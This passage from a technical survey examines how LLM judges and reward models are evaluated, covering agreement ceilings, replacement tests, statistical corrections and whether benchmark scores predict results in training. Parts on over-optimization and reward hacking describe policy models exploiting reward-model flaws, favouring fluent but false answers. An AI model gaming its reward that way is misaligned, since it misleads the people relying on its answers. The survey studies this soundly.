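The gap between them is largest at a 75–25 split, where it is 12.5 points.

A judge can therefore beat human agreement without having superhuman judgment. It only has to pick the popular answer more often than one person does, and people who vote for their own favorite aren't trying to pick the popular answer. This may be why the GPT-5.5 judge of research reports matched experts 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. It would be fairer to compare a judge with people who were asked to guess which answer most others prefer.

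Matching the rate at which people agree with each other is even weaker evidence that a judge can replace raters. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a study of question answering about meetings, cites a common argument for using judges, which is that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. But a judge and a rater with the same agreement rate can make very different errors. Raters depart from the majority in different ways, so their errors partly cancel out over a large panel. A judge that favors long answers will do so in every comparison, so collecting more of its verdicts won't remove the bias.

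The agreement rate between two raters also doesn't determine the ceiling for a judge. If raters agree 58% of the time, every pair might split them 70–30, in which case an ideal judge would match a single rater 70% of the time. But raters might instead be unanimous on 16% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and then an ideal judge would match a single rater only 58% of the time. To tell which case is closer to their data, researchers need more than two raters on at least some pairs.

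### More pairs or more raters?

With a fixed number of labels, researchers can cover many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. Let $V_b$ be the variance between pairs in the chance that a rater agrees with the evaluator, and $V_w$ the average variance of a single vote within a pair. With $T$ labels in total and $m$ per pair, the estimated agreement rate has a variance of

$$\frac{m V_b + V_w}{T}.$$

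For a fixed total number of labels, the standard error of the measured agreement rate is smallest when each pair gets one label ($m = 1$). Suppose raters split 70–30 on every pair and the evaluator picks the popular answer on 80% of pairs. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 1.5 points with one label per pair, 2.2 with ten and 2.9 with 25. For the same reason, one label per pair is also better for calibration measures that average over many pairs, such as ECE and the Brier score.

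New pairs take work, though, because somebody has to find prompts, generate answers and check them. If preparing a pair takes as much work as collecting $c$ labels, the best number of raters per pair is $\sqrt{c V_w/V_b}$, which is about three in this example when $c = 1$.

Researchers also need repeated labels to estimate the ceiling, to find pairs people disagree on, or to check an evaluator's predicted vote share on a particular pair. A sensible compromise is to collect one vote on most pairs and ten or more on a random subset. If researchers only want to know which of two evaluators agrees with people more often, they can skip labeling every pair on which both pick the same answer, since those pairs can't affect the difference.

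Comparing groups requires many more votes. To estimate agreement to within five points either way, with 95% confidence, researchers need up to about 380 single votes. Ten separate groups would need 3,800. Measuring the difference between two groups that precisely takes about 770 votes from each, because both estimates contain error. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing ten groups gives a 40% chance of at least one. Correcting for this while keeping the same margin roughly doubles the number of votes again. One rater can count toward several overlapping groups, such as an age group and a gender, which reduces the total.

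### The Alternative Annotator Test

An agreement rate doesn't settle whether a judge is good enough to replace raters, because no standard threshold exists. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the judge with each rater in turn:

1. At least three raters label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels the same items.
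2. The researchers set one rater aside, say Anna. For each item, they work out what share of the other raters gave the same label as Anna, and what share gave the same label as the judge.
3. They count how often the judge did at least as well as Anna, and how often Anna did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. They use a t-test to check whether Anna's advantage is smaller than a margin $\varepsilon$. If it clearly is, the judge wins against Anna.
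5. They repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose Anna and the judge tie on 70 of 100 items, the judge does better on 12, and Anna does better on 18. The judge does at least as well as Anna on 82% of items and she does at least as well as the judge on 88%, so her advantage is 6 points, with a standard error of about 5.5. The judge wins easily if the margin is 20 points, but the result is too uncertain for it to win if the margin is 10.

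A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Calderon, Reichart and Dror justify the margin by the money and effort a judge saves. They suggest margins of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. This makes the test most lenient where labels cost most, which may be the wrong choice in medicine, where mistakes can also do the most harm. They do allow researchers to take that harm into account when setting the margin. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3, and nearly all failed with margins below 0.05.

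They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On each of nine datasets, at least one model passed under some prompting method, but none passed on MT-Bench. MT-Bench had only about two experts per comparison, so setting one aside usually left a single person to compare with, which makes it hard for any judge to pass. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, no model passed without examples in its prompt. Two passed with four examples, apparently because the examples helped them use the scale as the experts did.

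Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with separate categories, a judge that always gives the majority label gets the best possible result. The test therefore suits researchers who want one label per item. It can't show how well a judge predicts disagreement, because a judge gets no credit for predicting that raters will be almost evenly divided on a pair.

### AltRA-Test: when raters label different items

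The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same raters to label the whole sample. Large preference datasets rarely meet this requirement, because many people each contribute a few votes. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes it. The new test still needs at least three labels per item, but they can come from any raters. It couldn't use the single votes in PPE.

The test measures what happens to agreement when a judge takes one seat on a panel. In each round, the researchers draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha, then replace one of the three labels on every item with the judge's and calculate it again. If $R_h$ is the alpha of the human panel and $R_m$ that of the mixed panel, the adjusted difference with three labels per item is

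$$R_m - R_h + 0.1 \times (1 - R_h).$$

They repeat this 300 times, and the judge passes if the adjusted difference is positive in at least 95% of the rounds.

The final term is the margin, which allows disagreement to rise by 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.40, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.34. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.90, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.89. The test therefore allows a larger drop in alpha on tasks where people disagree more.

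Omar and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew the right labels. With 100 items, the test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the raters, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of judges that were less accurate than the raters. At the same rate of false acceptances, it accepted more of the better judges than the Alternative Annotator Test did. Three labels per item was most efficient, so a basic test with 100 items takes about 300 human labels.

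They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95 (47%), but trying up to five prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task. All the models tested on restaurant reviews passed, while none passed on a dataset about loneliness. On MultiPref, the human panel's alpha was 0.28. Replacing one rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, and replacing one with Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 0.12.

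The best evidence that the test works on real data comes from CIFAR-10H, a set of images with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But labeling images is very different from judging preferences, such as which of two poems is better.

In 49 of the 71 passing cases, the judge raised the panel's agreement. Omar and colleagues suggest that such a judge may be better than another human rater. This is reasonable if the raters disagreed because some made mistakes, but if they disagreed because of taste, the increase is what we would expect from the agreement ceiling. On 70–30 pairs, replacing one of three raters with a judge that always picks the popular answer raises average agreement between panel members from 58% to 66%, simply because the judge never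 votes with the minority. For studies of disagreement, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, in which a judge also fails if it raises agreement too much.

The test is least useful when raters barely agree. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that. The test also can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the raters.

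A judge that passes on a mixed panel may not suit every group. On DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings, four models passed with all raters pooled. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Omar and colleagues conclude that pooling hid a mismatch with this group. That is plausible, but a judge that fits a group well can also fail if the group's data are too noisy.

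### Agreement, consistency and bias in 21 judges

A judge that can replace raters on one task may be a poor choice for another. *Reliability without Validity* compares 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, using about 541,000 verdicts from March and April 2026. These are five of them. The last two columns give the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places:

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Reversals, MT-Bench | Reversals, JudgeBench |
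|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 4% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 8% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 19% | 37% |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, probably in part because MT-Bench mostly records preferences, while JudgeBench records correctness. The ranks on MT-Bench also mean little, because neighboring judges' kappas usually differed by less than 0.01, which could be due to chance. All 21 judges had a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with a range of 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench.

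The gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench is large partly because kappa corrects for chance and partly because the study excludes human ties from raw agreement but apparently includes them in kappa. If people chose A, B and a tie about equally often, chance agreement would be one third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. Its actual kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement with ties included. If both figures treated ties the same way, the labels would have to be very uneven, which is a less plausible explanation.

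Qwen 3 8B gave consistent verdicts on repeated prompts, so repetition alone did not reveal its bias toward one position. It was even more sensitive to answer order on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Most judges were also less stable on JudgeBench, but the two best were more stable.

The study also reports almost no bias toward longer answers, with correlations of about 0.01 or less between verdicts and differences in length. This is surprisingly low, because people often prefer longer answers, so even an unbiased judge that agrees with them should show some correlation. The measure may have missed a real effect. The researchers also turned off or limited the models' reasoning, so the models might do better in normal use.

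The study recommends that developers report kappa, test both response orders, run each judge at least three times and use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. These checks cost little because they can reuse existing human labels. They complement a replacement test on the developer's own task but can't substitute for it.

### Correcting a judge's results with human labels

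Even a fairly accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give an extreme example with yes-or-no questions. Suppose several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong. Each extra correct answer disagrees with the judge and lowers the model's score, so the judge exactly reverses their true ranking. In a more realistic test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate as a judge but ranked the ten best models badly out of order.

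A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time for every model, its errors could raise one model's score by ten points and lower another's by ten, so only a true gap of more than 20 points would guarantee the right order. Researchers can correct for this with human labels on a sample of each model's answers, provided they don't assume the error is the same for all models.

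One correction uses two error rates. Suppose a judge compares a chatbot with a rival and says that the chatbot wins 55% of the time. In a sample with human labels, the judge recognizes 80% of the chatbot's real wins (its sensitivity) and 70% of its real losses (its specificity). The corrected win rate is

$$\frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.55 + 0.7 - 1}{0.8 + 0.7 - 1} = 0.5.$$

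If the chatbot actually wins half the time, the judge correctly reports 80% of those wins, which is 40% of all comparisons. It also counts 30% of the losses as wins, which adds another 15%. The reported win rate is therefore 55%, and the chatbot's apparent lead comes entirely from the judge's errors.

The formula dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) adapted it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and added confidence intervals that reflect the uncertainty in both error rates. The correction still works if the chatbot wins more often in the main test than in the labeled sample, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Either may change if the main test has harder prompts or a different style of answer. Lee and colleagues also assume that people agree on who won, or have settled their disagreements in advance.

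Prediction-powered inference, a more general method, starts from the judge's average and adds the average difference between human and judge scores in a labeled sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on all other items} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on labeled items}.$$

If the judge's win rate is 6 points higher than the human one on 200 labeled comparisons (56% versus 50%), researchers subtract 6 points from its win rate on the full set. A judge win rate of 55% on 10,000 comparisons then becomes an estimate of 49%. Researchers can also take a weighted average of this estimate and the plain human average, giving the judge less weight when its scores correlate weakly with human scores. The labeled comparisons must be a random sample of the whole test.

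The two methods can differ greatly in precision. The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a true win rate of 50%, with 200 human labels split evenly between wins and losses and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts:

| Judge | Human labels alone | Sensitivity and specificity | Best mix of human and judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 70% specificity | ±6.9 | ±11.9 | ±6.0 |
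| 95% for both | ±6.9 | ±3.4 | ±3.0 |

With the weaker judge, the correction based on error rates is worse than ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. The correction uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards what they show about the chatbot. It is therefore reasonable when the labeled sample has a different win rate from the main test, but poor when the sample is random.

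Other corrections adjust individual verdicts or use different assumptions. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a judge's score as a human score plus the effects of features such as length or tone. They use a small set of human labels to estimate how much each feature shifts the judge's score, then remove that shift. The method improved agreement and calibration for six judges on BiGGen Bench and Chatbot Arena, but it can directly correct only for features that have been measured. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two error rates into the estimate and allows them to vary between parts of the test.

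### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, whose paper appeared at ICLR 2025, proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between human and judge scores on individual items. However many verdicts the judge gives, it can make each human label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. Their main theorem says that this figure can't exceed two if the judge is no better at its task than the evaluated model is at its own. More exactly, it requires that the judge match the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. The proof also assumes that all scores are either 0 or 1, that the correction is unbiased, and that researchers choose the labeled items at random.

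Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of those answers correctly. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Combining the judge's grades with human labels then makes each human label worth only 1.8 labels used alone.

The conditions often don't hold for preference data. A chatbot that wins half of its comparisons scores 50%, and most judges match human votes more often than that. The formula with $\rho$ still applies, but the savings are usually modest. A judge that is equally good at recognizing wins and losses has to match more than 85% of the votes to make each one worth more than two. Wizwand lists 79.8% for a reward model on PPE's human votes, which would make each vote worth about 1.55. Disagreement between people reduces the possible savings further. If every pair splits 70–30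 and the chatbot's answer is the popular one half the time, even a judge that always picks the popular answer makes each vote worth only 1.19.

In experiments with MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain stayed below two in almost every case, and on MMLU it was often much lower. The clear exception was a leading model judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little.

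A judge can reduce the number of human labels needed even further when judging is easier than doing the task, or when developers have enough data to train a specialized evaluator. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the maximum reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Developers of the strongest models can't count on this larger reduction. If they would need 1,000 human labels without a judge, they should expect to need at least 500 with one, and new labels for each new model.

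## Does a good benchmark score predict good results in use?

An agreement rate describes an evaluator's verdicts on existing answers, but developers use reward models to get new and better answers, through best-of-N selection or by training a policy model. To find out whether benchmark scores predict success at these tasks, researchers use several reward models in the same way and correlate the quality of the resulting answers with the models' benchmark scores, as was done for CARB.

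The measure of quality is often another model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, let a second reward model, the "gold" one, stand in for people. So did Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same group. People judged the results in only one of these experiments:

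| Experiment | Reward models | Use | Measure of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues (RewardBench 2) | 113 | Best of 16 | Six tests with checkable answers and one graded by an AI judge |
| The same team | 17 | Reinforcement learning | Nine tests from a standard suite |
| Frick and colleagues (PPE) | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes |
| Zhou and colleagues (RMB) | About 8 | Best of 5 | Tests of general questions, hard user requests and harmful requests |
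| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N and reinforcement learning | Gold reward model |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 in the main experiment | Reinforcement learning | Gold reward model |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Gold reward model |

Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy model on a fixed set of preference pairs, which the reward model labels in advance.

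### Best-of-N selection

Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results fairly well. Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each test question, and each reward model picked one. The average quality of the picks correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. Scores in the Factuality domain were the best single predictor, and scores in the math domain predicted math and coding results well.

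This is the easiest case for the benchmark because the tasks are similar: picking a right answer out of 16 is much like picking one out of four. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which raises a correlation. For the 14 ordinary reward models that the team also used in reinforcement learning, the correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.65.

The researchers deliberately chose a weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many of the questions right that it mattered little which answer a reward model picked. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about selecting among a leading model's answers, where the differences are subtler.

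RMB's scores also correlated positively with best-of-N results, while those of the original RewardBench correlated poorly. Items that required picking the best of several answers were generally better predictors than pairs. Zhou and colleagues tried giving more weight to pairs on which two large judges repeatedly reached the same verdict, but this didn't improve the predictions.

A specialized benchmark can predict results well in its own field. *ToolRM* (2025) tests whether reward models recognize correct tool calls, in which a model runs an outside program with the right inputs. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with best-of-32 results, ranging from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on which model wrote the answers. For counseling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation with results of 0.70 for its own benchmark and 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The published p-values imply that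 the study tested only nine reward models, so that difference is negligible. The study also measured results only by how similar the chosen replies were to a reference counselor's replies, and a good reply can be quite different from the reference.

### Training a policy model

The link is much weaker when a reward model trains a policy model. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their own reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on the nine tests before training. These are five of them:

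| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

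The reward model with the highest benchmark score also gave the best results in best-of-N sampling, but training with it barely improved the policy model. The one that scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 was among those that improved the policy model most.

Nine reward models came from the Tulu line, like the policy model, and were trained on data that included Tulu's preference pairs. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, yet the policy models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Policy models trained with the three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored only 54.5 to 56.4. Two other reward models came from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork's data, and their policy models scored between those two groups.

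Across all 17 reward models, the published RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.72 with the results of training. Without the three models that learned from reversed labels, the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark identified those three as bad, but among the other 14, models with higher scores tended to produce worse training results because more of them didn't match the policy model.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy model, and they advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. The gap remained when they changed the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy model close to its starting point. But only three reward models came from the Llama line, and it's unclear from the experiment why they did badly. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base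 model, so the mismatch was smaller than one between unrelated families. The team also reported only the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any decline later in training.

### Human votes on trained models

PPE has the most direct evidence from human users. Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each scored all the answers, and each model's top-scoring answer to a prompt became the preferred one in a pair. DPO on each reward model's pairs produced one chatbot, and Chatbot Arena users compared the nine chatbots over six days.

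The best chatbot, trained with Athene-RM-70B, had an Elo rating of 1216, against 1178 for the untrained model, which is enough to win about 55% of the time. Four of the nine chatbots scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. The chatbots trained with the two Athene reward models came first and second. Several of the researchers had also worked on Athene, but the votes were blind.

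The team then checked which benchmark measures had predicted these ratings. Accuracy on individual human votes predicted them best, with a correlation of 0.77. Using a reward model's weakest categories instead of its average raised this to 0.80, perhaps because a policy model can exploit any weak spot. The accuracy of a reward model's overall ranking of 20 existing chatbots barely predicted the ratings. The published averages for PPE's correctness part give a correlation of about 0.60. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

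With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The experiment also favored PPE's human votes, because most of the training prompts and all the final votes came from the same website. The negative result for RewardBench is similarly uncertain, because the researchers had picked reward models that already scored well on it.

DPO does not need a separate reward model, because researchers can calculate an implicit score for each answer from the policy model's probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the accuracy of these implicit scores had little or no correlation with the quality of the model's answers.

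### The answers that matter during training

A benchmark measures a reward model's accuracy on answers from many models, but training depends on its accuracy on answers from the one model being trained. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs from a public dataset and another on pairs written by their policy model, Pythia-2.8B. The first ranked 76% of new public pairs correctly but only 59% of Pythia's, while the second ranked 63% and 66% correctly. A benchmark built from the public pairs would have scored the first higher, yet training with reward models like it worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

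Wen and colleagues found that building the test from the policy model's own answers didn't consistently make it better at predicting results in use. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. On RewardBench's prompts, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different outcomes. The quality of the test answers mattered more than whether the policy model wrote them. For reinforcement learning, the best test pairs matched a very good answer with a mediocre one, because a policy model soon stops writing bad answers. For best-of-N, pairs of mediocre and bad answers were more informative.

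### Over-optimization

Training and selection also favor answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly, except that it gives its highest score to one kind of fluent but false answer. If the policy model writes such an answer 1% of the time, the reward model is still about 98% accurate on random pairs. But selecting the highest-scoring of four answers yields a false one 4% of the time, and selecting from 100 yields one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning could make the policy model give this kind of answer most of the time.

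In over-optimization, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes it, the reward model's scores almost always keep rising during training, while true quality rises for a time and then often falls. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem. It also occurs in best-of-N selection, as in PPE, where many reward models picked worse answers to coding problems as the number of candidates grew toward 32.

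Wen and colleagues work out how much over-optimization to expect from a reward model's accuracy in a simple case. Suppose its score is the true quality plus random noise, and both follow a bell curve. They solve the resulting equations numerically, but the answer has a short form. If the reward model ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly, then

$$\frac{\text{rise in true quality}}{\text{rise in the reward model's score}} = \cos^2(\pi a).$$

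When the errors are random, quality never falls, and the share of the apparent improvement that is real is about 90% at 90% accuracy, 65% at 80%, and 35% at 70%. In the experiments, some combinations of reward model and gold model behaved this way, but in others with similar accuracy, quality fell as selection became stricter. An accuracy score doesn't show whether errors are random or come from a systematic bias, such as the one toward fluent falsehoods.

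Experiments with a gold reward model probably understate the problem of over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used this approach and acknowledges that the method leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. For example, raters may choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked.

### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. The further an answer's score exceeds the average for its prompt, the more each update raises the probability of that answer. If the policy model's three likely answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the order may be perfect, but training will change the model very little.

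Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers the policy model is likely to write. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Putting all reward models on the same overall scale doesn't solve the problem, because a reward model may clearly separate good answers from gibberish and still give nearly equal scores to everything the policy model would write.

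To test this, the researchers took the gold reward model and moved its scores closer together without changing their order. The resulting model was perfectly accurate but improved the policy model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training data, the policy model's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and −0.51 with accuracy on the public pairs. These figures come from six reward models, and the negative correlation is partly due to the researchers having built one of the six to be accurate but to improve the policy model slowly.

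Accuracy still matters in longer training. The less accurate reward models stopped improving the policy model sooner, and some could eventually make it worse. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so closely spaced scores do no harm there.

Reward variance also depends on the policy model. When Razin and colleagues trained several policy models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy model to another. A single leaderboard therefore can't show which reward model will work best for training every policy model.

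### Can another score predict better?

Some mistakes by a reward model do no harm, and Shang and colleagues prove that some even help. In one simulation, the correct scores are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one, and −1 for all others. If the policy model starts out much more likely to write the mediocre answer, training with the correct scores concentrates on that answer and stalls. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the policy model learns to write the best answer without stalling.

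The team therefore adjusted the accuracy score. The adjusted score doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the average of the policy model's own answers, since training would discourage those answers anyway. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did. But in tests with four policy models, every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. The team saw similar trends when it used RewardBench 2 to measure accuracy, and when a GPT judge compared the trained models' answers.

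Two other papers report much higher correlations for new scores that they themselves propose. *R-Align* (2026) evaluates judges that give reasons and uses them to train policy models. The accuracy of the judges' verdicts had correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy models' results, depending on the benchmark. On HelpSteer3, a score that also checks the reasons reached 0.95. But verdict accuracy there ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which makes a low correlation for it likely. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measures how badly altered inputs disrupt a reward model. This measure had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the trained policy models' performance, but those models were tested on inputs altered in similar ways, so it may predict ordinary use less well.

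Wen and colleagues suggest a simpler change: including more answers per prompt. When the total number of answers was fixed, benchmarks with more answers per prompt generally predicted results better than those with more prompts. With a fixed budget for human comparisons, adding answers per prompt helped for best-of-N but not much for reinforcement learning.

### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark's score can also become less informative over time. Its prompts may end up in the training data of new reward models, whose scores then partly reflect memorization. Frick and colleagues consider this a real possibility for PPE, and note that they can replace its votes with new ones from the same website. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts in RewardBench 2 against 20 common chatbot tests and found no overlap. This makes the benchmark's correlations with such tests more credible, but new reward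 models can still be trained on its prompts now that they are public.

Developers can also tune a reward model to a benchmark without copying any of its items. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, two reward models had the same base model and training settings but different preference data. One was trained on data that Skywork's developers had selected from existing datasets to produce high scores on existing benchmarks.

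| Preference data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human votes | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 78.8 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 | 61.0 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Skywork's data raised the RewardBench score by 8 points and the RewardBench 2 score by 6, but all three other results fell. A developer comparing only the two RewardBench scores would therefore have picked the worse reward model for these uses. This doesn't prove over-tuning, because Skywork's data helped most with safety and staying on topic, which the best-of-16 tests don't cover. Tulu's data also had an advantage in those tests because it included answers from the model that wrote the 16 candidates.

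Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agree less closely for other developers' public reward models than for their own. They see this as a possible sign that those developers had optimized for the first version.

Benchmark answers also become outdated. PPE's answers came from models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and many of the answers in RewardBench 2 came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. For RewardBench 2's Safety domain, most recent models already declined the requests correctly, so the team had to get unsafe answers from weaker models or by tricking stronger ones. In its Factuality domain, reward models found it harder to spot mistakes that models had made naturally than mistakes planted on request. An evaluator that catches older models' mistakes may therefore miss the rarer, subtler ones that newer models make.

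### Does better calibration lead to better models?

There is very little evidence that a good benchmark score predicts good results in use. Gehrmann hypothesizes that overlooked calibration problems may contribute to the weak link between benchmark scores and the performance of trained models.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a reward model's expected calibration error (ECE) predicts its results in use. ECE had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with best-of-N results and 0.06 with reinforcement learning results, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy on the same data. This counts against using ECE to choose a reward model, but the preferences came from a gold reward model, so the test did not measure how well reward models predict the way people's preferences split. The ten reward models also differed mainly in how many flipped labels they were trained on. More flipped labels should make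 a reward model less accurate and less confident, so its calibration could stay about the same while it became less useful.

In PPE's comparison, accuracy predicted the human ratings better than a Brier score did. But that Brier score measured confidence about which of two chatbots ranks higher overall, not about how many people prefer a particular answer.

Temperature scaling can't improve most of these results. It leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so best-of-N selection picks the same answers, and the training pairs in PPE's experiment would have been the same. In reinforcement learning, it has the same effect as strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which a developer can do directly.

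Training a reward model on vote shares can change how it ranks answers as well as its calibration, so any improvement in the policy model may come only from greater accuracy. Separating the two effects would require people to compare policy models trained with reward models that are equally accurate on the policy model's answers but differently calibrated, which none of these experiments did.

Calibration could still matter in a way these outcome measures would miss. If 60% of users prefer short answers but a reward model gives that preference a probability near 100%, training will push the policy model strongly toward short answers for everyone. Those answers would still win 60% of the votes, so a test would also have to measure how varied the policy model's answers are, or how satisfied the other 40% of users are.
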